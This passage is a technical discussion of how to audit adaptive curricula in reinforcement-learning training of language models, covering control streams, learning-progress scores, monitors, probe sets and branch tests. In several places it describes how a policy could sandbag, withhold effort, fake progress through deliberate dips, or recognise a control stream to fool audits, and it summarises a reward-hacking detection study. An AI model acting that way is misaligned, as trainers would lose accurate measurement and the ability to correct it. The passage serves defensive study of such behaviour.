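| Pass rates in scoring rollouts and in fresh rollouts, over every scored problem | A policy that performs differently when its rollouts set the score | Different prompts, limits or checkpoints |
| The policy's pass rate minus an anchor model's, by subject | A policy that fails problems within its ability | Ordinary differences between the two models |
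| Kinds of failure on easy problems, selected against control | Crashes, flaky tests or checker errors that drive selection | A filter that raises the number of failures of every kind |

Comparing the policy with an anchor works best on the control stream. A variance rule selects problems where the policy has middling results, so an anchor that reliably solves those problems will outscore the policy on the selected data even if the policy is performing at its full ability. On the control stream, an auditor can look for whole subjects where the policy does worse than a weaker model and check whether the selection rule favours those subjects.

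For the third comparison, an auditor takes problems that the anchor almost always solves and sorts the policy's failures into crashes, time-outs, cut-off answers, rejected formats and real mistakes. The filter roughly triples failures on a problem with a 95% pass rate, from 5% of rollouts to 15%, so raw counts will always look worse in the selected data, and each cause's share of the failures is more informative. If crashes cause a tenth of the failures in the control stream and more than half in the selected stream, the rule is selecting problems because of their crashes. This comparison deserves the most attention because accidents are the most likely source of inflation.

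### How many problems an audit needs

Suppose an auditor takes one outcome per problem from each stream and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of problems needed in each stream is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two average pass rates. Near 50%, about 400 problems per stream are enough to detect a difference of ten points. Five points takes about 1,560, and two points takes about 9,800. On easy problems the same effort goes further, because results there vary less. About 430 problems per stream can separate a pass rate of 95% from one of 90%.

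Adding rollouts per problem helps less than adding problems, because problems differ in difficulty. If true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, using eight rollouts per problem instead of one reduces the number of problems needed to detect a ten-point difference from about 400 to about 160, but increases the number of rollouts from 400 to 1,300. Comparing scoring rollouts with fresh rollouts on the same problems requires far fewer problems, because differences in difficulty cancel out. With eight of each per problem, 33 problems are enough if the shift in pass rate is similar on all of them.

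With 64 places per batch and a random share of 20%, a control stream reaches 400 problems in about 31 steps. An auditor who tests every 31 steps would run 16 tests in a 500-step run and, if nothing were wrong, would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. Tightening the threshold to keep the overall risk at 5% raises the number of problems needed from about 400 to about 720.

### What an audit misses

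Comparing the two streams can't detect behaviour that is the same in both. If a policy fails half the algebra problems it could solve, whichever stream they come from, its pass rate on a given algebra problem will be the same in both streams. Only the comparison with an anchor could reveal this, and that won't work if the anchor underperforms in the same way, as the policy's own starting checkpoint may.

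A policy that could recognise the control stream might also perform well there and hold back elsewhere. Identical prompts and hidden draws make the stream hard to recognise, at least for a policy that can't read the training system's logs. A more ordinary problem is a faulty checker, whose errors affect all three comparisons if it grades both streams and the anchor.

An overall average can also miss a large effect on a few problems. If a policy withholds on 2% of problems and its pass rate on them drops by 45 points, the overall pass rate falls by 0.9 points. Detecting that would take about 48,000 problems per stream. An auditor has a better chance of detecting the effect by comparing pass rates within subjects or types of task, but has to guess in advance which ones to check.

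### Training on different slices

All these comparisons concern pass rates, so they don't show whether a model learns more from the selected problems than from the ones left out. The direct test is to train separate models on each kind and compare them.

Wang and colleagues compared selected data with the data left out for RAGEN-2. At each step they ranked the Sokoban problems by reward variance and split them into quarters, and each of four runs trained on only one quarter. The last column is their measure of how much the model's reasoning depends on the question.

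| Quarter | Reward variance | Success | Dependence on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The paper describes the decline in success as monotonic, but the last two quarters are in the wrong order. That difference of 0.3 points is almost certainly noise. For an unfiltered run on the same puzzle with the same model and batch layout, the paper gives 12.9% in one place and 15.6% in another. The gap of about nine points between the upper and lower halves is much stronger evidence of a decline.

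The lower half had almost no variance, so the experiment mainly confirms that a policy learns little from problems with nearly identical rewards. The small gap between the top two quarters gives little reason to think that more variance is better once there is some. Sokoban moves also have no randomness, so the experiment doesn't test variance that comes from luck.

Another experiment in the paper raised the variance artificially by keeping all eight problems in each batch but training only on the half of the rollouts with the most extreme rewards. Success was 16.8%, compared with 12.9% for no filter and 23.6% for choosing whole problems by variance. Dependence on the question fell to 0.20, from 0.83 without a filter, whereas choosing whole problems raised it to 1.80. Raising the variance this way therefore came with reasoning that was less tied to the question, although the paper doesn't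 repeat the runs to show how stable this result is.

In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared slices of training data using a score unrelated to rewards. They identified 46 attention heads (components of the model) that seem to matter for reasoning, and measured how strongly each problem activates them before training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on a tenth of a varied pool of 17,186 problems. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, the tenth with the weakest activation beat a random tenth by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva and 1.6 on OlympiadBench, but did worse by 0.6 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on AIME.

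On a narrow pool of 8,523 olympiad problems, the slices did not differ detectably across three seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the problems with the strongest activation did best. A lab that audits a selection rule on one pool and one model therefore can't assume the result carries over to another pool or model. The reasoning-head explanation is also uncertain, because choosing problems by 46 random heads gave 85.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the best slice's 85.8%, though results varied widely between seeds.

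These runs also show that training reward is a poor measure of a curriculum's value. The slice with the weakest activation ended with a training reward of 0.27 but generalised best on three of the five benchmarks. A problem set chosen by another method reached 0.78 but did worse than random selection on AIME. Across all the runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18.

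### Selection against uniform sampling

The largest controlled comparison of data selection with uniform sampling found no reliable benefit. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, logic and science, using 13 set-ups with 12 matched seeds each. GRPO with uniform sampling raised average accuracy by 7.76 points. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting data clearly changed that result, and none of the three methods for adapting the mix of subjects clearly beat a fixed mix.

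| Method | Difference from its control, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep problems with solve rates between 20% and 80% | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| Keep the responses with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Favour subjects with large advantages or few samples | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |

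Liang and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the methods equivalent, and the intervals include gains of up to about a point. Their selection methods also ran after the policy had generated its rollouts, and the trainer didn't refill the batch. The results therefore don't show whether a method such as GRESO can reach the same accuracy with fewer rollouts.

The study also shows that smaller comparisons can mislead. With three seeds, keeping the largest advantages was the best selection method, but with twelve it fell below uniform sampling. On a related model, the rankings of methods with and without the logic benchmarks in the average had a correlation of −0.33. An early evaluation program silently scored some maths tasks as zero, so Liang and colleagues had to discard those results.

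They also ran the most important control for auditing a filter, which is to keep the same number of groups or responses but pick them at random. Averaged over three seeds, the solve-rate filter scored 53.8% and its random counterpart 54.3%. The variance method scored 53.4% and its random counterpart 50.9%, but the random runs varied by about three points.

Tests of fixed schedules, which don't depend on the policy's results, support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained several models on synthetic arithmetic and logic puzzles and found no consistent advantage for any order of difficulty over random order. For example, on the longest arithmetic problems, the smallest Llama model went from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with an easy-to-hard order. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026)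 found that a much smaller model did better with uniform mixing than with stages of rising difficulty. They suggest that each new stage overwrites some of what the model learned in the previous one.

*Goldilocks RL*, GradAlign and Bae and colleagues' online filter all beat uniform sampling in their own tests, although other comparisons favour uniform sampling or find a tie. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) finds, over three seeds, that moving from medium to moderately harder problems during training works better than staying with medium ones, but that moving to even harder problems reduces accuracy.

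Matching the control to the adaptive runs can reverse a comparison with uniform sampling. *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, a Stanford course project by Li, reports that none of four adaptive methods beat uniform sampling. But the uniform run that outscored them never updated the copy of the model that generated its rollouts, while the adaptive runs updated theirs every 25 steps. A uniform run with the same updates scored 0.438, lower than all four adaptive runs (0.447 to 0.471). Each run used one seed and was tested on 50 problems, so neither ranking is strong evidence.

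A benchmark score at the end of a run is therefore a weak test of a curriculum. The spread between seeds in Liang and colleagues' experiment implies that a lab would need about a dozen pairs of runs to detect a one-point loss, and more than 40 to detect a half-point loss. A single pair would reveal only severe damage, such as the 22-point loss that GradAlign's coin-flip problems caused under a rule that favoured pass rates near 50%.

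## How can one tell over a long run that the curriculum still follows learning?

An audit describes a curriculum at one stage of training. Over a long run, the learner's ability to learn can decline, and a selection rule that relies on the learner's results can then select the wrong data, even if nobody has tried to influence it.

### A learner that stops learning

*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) tracks this decline in Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics tasks. The tasks come in three sizes, and the larger ones allow more shapes, joints and thrusters. The agents trained with PPO for two billion steps, with five seeds per method. Their curriculum was Prioritized Level Replay, which stores levels and replays those with the highest positive value loss, a measure of how far results exceed the value network's predictions.

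On the largest tasks, the rule kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability, p(1−p). Meanwhile, the network's parameters grew, its representations became more alike, and its predictions got worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out. These faults may in turn have affected the curriculum, because positive value loss depends on the value network's errors. A network that predicts too little return can raise a level's score even if the agent can no longer learn there.

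Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the selection rule and changed only the learner. They capped the size of the value network's parameters after every update and had the network predict a probability for each of several ranges of return instead of a single number. Solve rates and returns rose at all three task sizes, and positive value loss fell. On the smallest tasks, they continued training to five billion steps. The ordinary agent's return declined after the first two billion, while the stabilised agent kept its solve rate and its return continued to rise. A comparison that stopped at two billion steps would therefore have understated the difference.

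The average learnability of the replayed levels was a poor guide to how well the agents performed. Stabilising the learner improved performance on tasks of every size, but average learnability stayed about the same on the small tasks, rose on the medium ones and fell late in training on the large ones.

The same two changes also helped agents that trained on randomly drawn levels, so the experiment doesn't show that the curriculum caused the decline. Both changes act on the value network, which GRPO doesn't have, so they can't be applied directly to most language-model training.

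### Levels where no improvement is possible

A curriculum can also get stuck when the learner is healthy and the score is exact. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left or the right end, and the agent can't see which. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for choosing the wrong end. The agent can only guess, for an average reward of 0, while an agent that knew where the goal was would get 1. The regret therefore stays at 1 however long the agent trains. In the ordinary mazes in the same collection, the reward for reaching the goal is 0.9, so the regret is never more than 0.9. A rule that picks the highest regret eventually selects only the two T-mazes, even though the agent could still improve on the ordinary ones.

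Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. Their remedy holds the agent's behaviour fixed on the levels where the rule has settled, excludes those levels from selection, and repeats the process on the rest. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that the mismatch in Kinetix resembles regret stagnation, but they don't show that the regret there could not be reduced.

Selecting by reward variance can also favour tasks that produce no net learning. An agent that guesses solves each T-maze half the time, so both mazes get the maximum variance, p(1−p) = 0.25. Training on one maze favours turning left and training on the other favours turning right, so the updates cancel. Grading the same response twice wouldn't expose the problem, because a left turn always succeeds in one maze and always fails in the other. Two copies of a question with conflicting reference answers would have the same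 effect in language-model data.

### Progress as a change in performance

All of these scores describe performance at one moment. *Learning progress* is the change in performance over a stretch of training. In the notation of Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, the progress on task m over n rounds is

LP = P(m; π(i+n)) − P(m; π(i))

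where π(i) is the policy at round i and P is its performance on the task.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Early versions rewarded agents for improving their predictions, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding improvement in competence instead, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *CURIOUS* (2018) defines progress as the rate of change of an agent's success probability, so tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it can't solve both get little attention. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) uses progress as the reward for a teacher that picks the tasks.

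Measuring progress is attractive because pure noise produces none. A coin flip keeps a pass rate of 0.5 forever, so it gets the highest possible variance score but has an expected progress of zero. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits Oudeyer's group with the insight that agents get stuck in unpredictable situations when rewarded for their level of performance, but not when rewarded for improvement.

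How a trainer measures progress decides how much of this protection survives. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, compared several measures in supervised learning. The simplest, prediction gain, is the fall in loss on an example after the network has trained on that same example. For a small step they derive

expected prediction gain = true progress + (step size × gradient variance)

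The gradient variance is how much examples from one task pull the parameters in different directions. Random labels increase this variance, so noise re-enters the measure through the second term. Measuring the fall in loss on a fresh example from the same task removes the bias but is less precise. On a suite of 20 question-answering tasks, the biased measure still helped more. Graves and colleagues also found uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark", years before the language-model comparisons that reached a similar conclusion.

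Some language-model curricula measure a real change in performance, while others use terms like "learning gain" for statistics that don't. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups questions by the number of reasoning steps they need and rewards a group when accuracy on a validation set exceeds its running average. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines "learning gain" as the average absolute advantage. If an advantage is the reward minus the pass rate p, that average is 2p(1−p), twice the reward variance, so it is highest at a 50% pass rate, even if the model is only guessing.

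Even an exact measure of progress isn't enough to choose tasks well. Pappalardo and colleagues prove that picking the task with the most expected progress is best if all tasks matter equally, training on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and that training doesn't change what the learner can learn later. Neural networks share parameters across tasks, so training on one usually has an immediate effect on others. A measured score also reflects past progress, which may have ended, and it can't rank tasks the learner has never succeeded at.

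Their own method uses a language model to predict, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others, and gives extra weight to progress on tasks likely to help with many others. The learner can't change those predictions, but it can change which of them count, because the method leaves out benefits to tasks the learner already solves.

### How a dip passes for progress

Progress is the difference between later and earlier performance, so a policy can raise it by doing worse first. If a policy that can pass a task 95% of the time drops to 50% and then recovers, its measured progress is 45 points even though it has learned nothing. It can repeat this indefinitely.

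Many methods make this easier by ignoring the sign of the change. This is reasonable, because a falling pass rate often means that the learner is forgetting the task and needs to practise it again. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a typical formula. The trainer tests the learner on each task at regular intervals, with ten attempts per test. It adds the last three scores, subtracts the sum of the three before those, takes the absolute value and divides by six. The values below are averages calculated from this formula, including sampling error.

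| Task | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Mastered, steady at 95% | 0.02 |
| Coin flip, steady at 50% | 0.05 |
| Near 50% and rising by 4 points per test | 0.07 |
| Mastered, with a single test at 50% | 0.08 for the next six tests |

A single bad test ranks a mastered task above one where the learner is really improving, and keeps it there for six rounds. A variance score based on the latest test would return to normal at the next test. If the test rollouts are never used in an update, training doesn't penalize the learner for the low score.

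A further weakness is that removing the sign makes sampling error count as progress. The coin flip therefore gets about 70% of the real learner's score, although its true progress is zero. Keeping the sign brings the average back to zero, and using a hundred attempts per test instead of ten would reduce the coin flip's score to below 0.02.

The T-mazes combine both weaknesses. Training on the left-hand maze raises its pass rate and lowers the right-hand maze's by the same amount. That drop gives the right-hand maze a high score, so the trainer switches to it, and the cycle can continue indefinitely with no net gain. Summing signed progress over all tasks would reveal this, because the two changes cancel.

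None of these papers reports a learner that produced such dips on purpose. Forgetting and relearning produces the same pattern by accident.

### Measuring against the best past result

A trainer can count a result as progress only if it exceeds the previous best, which means recovering from a dip doesn't count. The total progress counted over a run then can't exceed the difference between the first result and the best one, so a learner can't keep getting credit for the same ability.

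This protection doesn't cover a policy that performs below its ability from the start. A policy that could already pass a task 95% of the time might start at 50% and raise its pass rate gradually, which would look like steady learning. But it could do this only once for each task.

Noise also inflates the best recorded result, because the best of many measurements is usually a lucky one. If a trainer tests a task 20 times with 64 attempts each and the true pass rate stays at 50%, the best result will average about 62%. A real improvement of 10 points would then usually go unnoticed. The trainer can reduce this error by confirming each new best on fresh rollouts before recording it.

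The rule also ignores forgetting, so it needs a separate check for tasks on which performance has fallen below its best. That check shouldn't directly determine selection, because a drop in performance could then make a task more likely to be selected. Maximum Monte Carlo, for example, scores a task by the gap between the best past return and the value network's prediction, so after performance drops, the score rises as soon as the predictions fall too.

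### Which monitors depend on the policy?

A trainer can check the curriculum from outside using several measurements, but each one depends partly on the policy.

| Monitor | Where the numbers come from | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average selection score | The policy's results on candidate problems | Anything that inflates the score |
| Entropy or mutual information | The policy's own probabilities | Text that looks varied or specific but isn't useful |
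| Size of parameters and gradients, variety of representations | The network's internals | The same reading can accompany good or bad learning |
| Success on the control stream | The policy's rollouts on randomly drawn training problems | Memorised answers |
| Success on a probe set | The policy's rollouts on problems kept out of training | People who tune the run to improve it |

Obando-Ceron and colleagues give examples of the ambiguity in the third row. Gradients were largest on the smallest tasks, where agents did best. A standard measure of representation diversity fell sharply as learning failed on the large tasks. But on the small and medium tasks, the better-performing agents ended with lower values than the others.

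The mutual-information monitor that Wang and colleagues use to detect template collapse is the best-tested of those based on the policy's probabilities. It measures whether the reasoning depends on the question:

1. The trainer takes a batch of questions with several samples of the policy's reasoning for each.
2. It computes how probable the policy finds each sample after every question in the batch, not just after the question that produced it.
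3. It counts how often the sample's own question gives the highest probability.

If the reasoning becomes a stock template, the count falls to chance (1.6% for 64 questions). A continuous version compares the probability of the reasoning under the true question with the average over the batch. Entropy, the usual monitor, can't detect this collapse because it measures only how varied the answers to one question are. Without filtering, the mutual-information measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

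Across runs with different settings, one version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is useful for an early warning but too weak to judge a single run. Part of the correlation may come from the experiment's design, because the runs differed in how strongly they filtered by reward variance, and stronger filtering raised both the measure and the success rate.

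The policy supplies both the reasoning and the probabilities, on questions it already trains on. If it habitually restated the question before answering, its samples would be easy to match to their questions, even if the rest of the reasoning didn't use the question. A trainer could reduce the policy's influence by having a frozen model compute the probabilities on questions outside the training pool, so that the policy controls only the text.

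### Alarms that also fire on improvement

Many monitors detect that a policy has changed without showing whether the change is good. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) gives a small example. Its author trained several versions of a half-billion-parameter model to play Wordle. The "hacked" versions scored higher on a flawed reward that overvalued letters in the wrong place, while their true score, which rewards solving games quickly, fell.

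The experiment tested whether 2,000 logged games from an ordinary policy could be used to identify hacked policies. A standard method weights each logged game by how likely the new policy would have been to play it. If the new policy plays very differently, a few games carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures what share of the logged games still count, and values below 0.05 triggered the alarm. The shared starting model had a true score of about 0.25.

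| Policy | True score | Effective sample size | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | 0.26 | 0.64 | No |
| Real improver | 0.53 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Degraded | 0.17 | 0.12 | No |
| Three hacked versions | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.00 | Yes |

The alarm fired on all three hacked policies, but it also fired on the policy that had doubled its true score, and it missed the degraded one. A second comparison used a hacked policy and a benign one that were about equally far from the logging policy. None of six diagnostics passed a predefined test for responding to hacking rather than to distance.

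The choice of outcome also mattered, because a monitor that counted only solved games would have shown one hacked version improving when its true score fell. That version solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53% for the starting model, but took longer over them, which lowered its true score from 0.245 to 0.207.

This result comes from one seed in a toy setting. Seven attempts to produce the hacking by reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hacked versions to imitate a scripted player. Still, the result applies to any long run in which a trainer watches for unusual change. A curriculum that works well also changes the policy quickly, so after an alarm the trainer should test performance directly before drawing a conclusion.

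### A probe set and how it wears out

That direct test needs a *probe set*, a set of problems that are used only to measure progress and that the selection rule can never pick for training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used hand-designed Kinetix levels this way.

A probe set should include skills that the curriculum doesn't train. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from customer-service conversations and was tested on held-out tasks every three days for a month. Its training covered airline and retail tasks but never telecom.

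| Share of lessons that were truly successful | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 20% | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |

(Figures are the percentage of exam tasks completed, averaged over three seeds.)

The exams showed a collapse in airline tasks when the lessons were poor. When the lessons were perfect, the model lost two thirds of its telecom score, though an exam on airline tasks alone would have looked reassuring. The exams were small, so changes of less than about ten points are within the noise. They also left out conversations that broke down, for example by looping past the length limit. Counting those as failures would have lowered the collapsed runs' scores further, so a trainer should decide how to treat such cases before the run begins.

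A probe set loses value when its results start to guide the run. *Ladders of Thought* rewards question groups for gains on its validation set, so that set is part of the selection rule and can't serve as an independent check on it. People can cause the same problem more slowly by using probe results to choose settings. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings and keeps the one with the best result on 400 probe problems, with one attempt at each. If the problems' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the winner will score about four percentage points above its true average pass rate on those problems.

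In the Wordle study, for example, one recipe met the author's criterion for hacking because the true score appeared to fall by 0.051. With a more precise evaluation, two repeats showed changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.

Periodically replacing some of the problems limits both tuning and accidental leaks into training data. The new problems may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change of set can look like a change in ability. The trainer can correct for this by running the same checkpoint on the outgoing and incoming problems and subtracting the difference in scores. It also helps to keep a second set that nobody consults until the end of the run, or until a major decision depends on it.

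### Branching from a checkpoint

A rising probe score shows that the policy is learning, but not that the curriculum deserves the credit. The most direct test is to split the run:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state.
2. One branch continues on the curriculum. Another trains on uniform draws from the same pool, with the same number of rollouts.
3. After a fixed number of steps, both branches attempt the probe set.
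4. The trainer repeats the comparison with different seeds.

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on a small version of this test. A teacher model writes sets of 64 maths problems for a student that has failed each of its target problems in all 128 attempts. A copy of the student trains on a set for ten steps, and the teacher's reward is the copy's improvement on a sample of real target problems. The student then returns to its starting state. The improved student becomes the new baseline only when the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point. A temporary dip in the copy's performance therefore lowers the teacher's reward and disappears when the student reverts.

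Sundaram and colleagues compared teachers rewarded for students' measured progress with teachers rewarded for problems of middling difficulty. One in three of the teachers rewarded for difficulty produced problems that gave students little or no progress. Their problems also became much more alike. A sample of 128 contained effectively 11 distinct ideas, against 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for progress. Only a third of the problems that best helped students came with fully correct answers, compared with 55% for the teachers rewarded for difficulty, so checking the answers would have favoured the worse teacher.

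They also trained fresh students on the successful problems, which separates the value of the problems from the history of one student. On the hard problems from the MATH collection, with 32 attempts per problem, these students gained 9.3 percentage points over direct training, slightly more than the 8.5 gained by the student that had gone through the whole process. When neither of the first two branches improves, it is worth adding a third that trains a fresh model on the curriculum. If the fresh model learns and the current one doesn't, the current model has deteriorated, as in Kinetix. If neither learns, the problems are more likely to be at fault.

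The main drawback is the extra computation, which Sundaram and colleagues name as their method's primary limitation. If a 50-step comparison starts every 500 steps, the main run can serve as the curriculum branch, so a single comparison adds 10% to the training. Four matched pairs would add 70%. A 50-step branch with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem uses 25,600 rollouts, and testing both branches on 1,000 probe problems with eight attempts per problem takes another 16,000.

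With those resources, the probe can reliably detect a difference of about 1.8 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. The gaps that matter are often smaller. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports 44.8% accuracy on logic puzzles after training in order of difficulty and 41.2% after random mixing. If that 3.6-point gap built up evenly over the whole run, a branch a tenth as long would show a gap of less than half a point.

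Short branches can therefore detect a curriculum that does serious damage, but not one that is slightly worse than uniform sampling. They also miss delayed benefits, the third of Pappalardo and colleagues' conditions, so a curriculum that prepares the policy for later training may do worse in a 50-step comparison and still be better overall. A sensible schedule would use a few long branches at planned points and a short one whenever a monitor that uses less compute raises an alarm.

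### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

A stricter threshold prevents false alarms from repeated audits only if the number of audits is known in advance, but a trainer often wants to keep testing until the answer is clear.

The trainer can check this with a test based on imaginary bets. The trainer repeatedly draws a probe problem at random and lets each branch attempt it once. Draws on which both succeed or both fail don't count. If the branches are equally good on average, each is equally likely to win when only one succeeds. The trainer starts with a balance of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the uniform branch wins, and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever the curriculum branch wins. If the curriculum branch is at least as good, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The trainer can therefore check after every draw, stop at any time,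 and treat a balance of 20 as an alarm.

The extra freedom adds little to the number of disagreements needed. If the uniform branch wins 60% of them, the balance reaches 20 after about 150. An ordinary one-sided test with a single look needs about as many for an 80% chance of detection. With pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the branches disagree on about a third of draws, so 150 disagreements take around 450 draws, and the 60% win rate corresponds to a loss of nearly seven percentage points.

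To estimate the size of a difference instead of only raising an alarm, a trainer can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single look chosen beforehand. If the results have roughly normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, one such sequence extends on either side of the average of n results by

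σ × √[(n + r) × ln((n + r) / (0.0025 r))] / n

where r is a constant that the trainer fixes beforehand. With r = 100 and 1,000 results, the interval is about 55% wider than an ordinary one.

The trainer should restart either method at each branch test, because good early results can hide a late failure. If the curriculum works well at first, the betting balance shrinks. After 200 disagreements of which the curriculum wins 60%, the balance would typically be about five millionths, and it would take several hundred more disagreements in the uniform branch's favour just to return it to 1. A confidence sequence has a similar problem, because it averages early and late results while the true difference changes. The trainer should also divide the 5% risk among the tests. With ten planned tests, each would raise an alarm at a balance of 200, which takes about 260 disagreements instead of 150.
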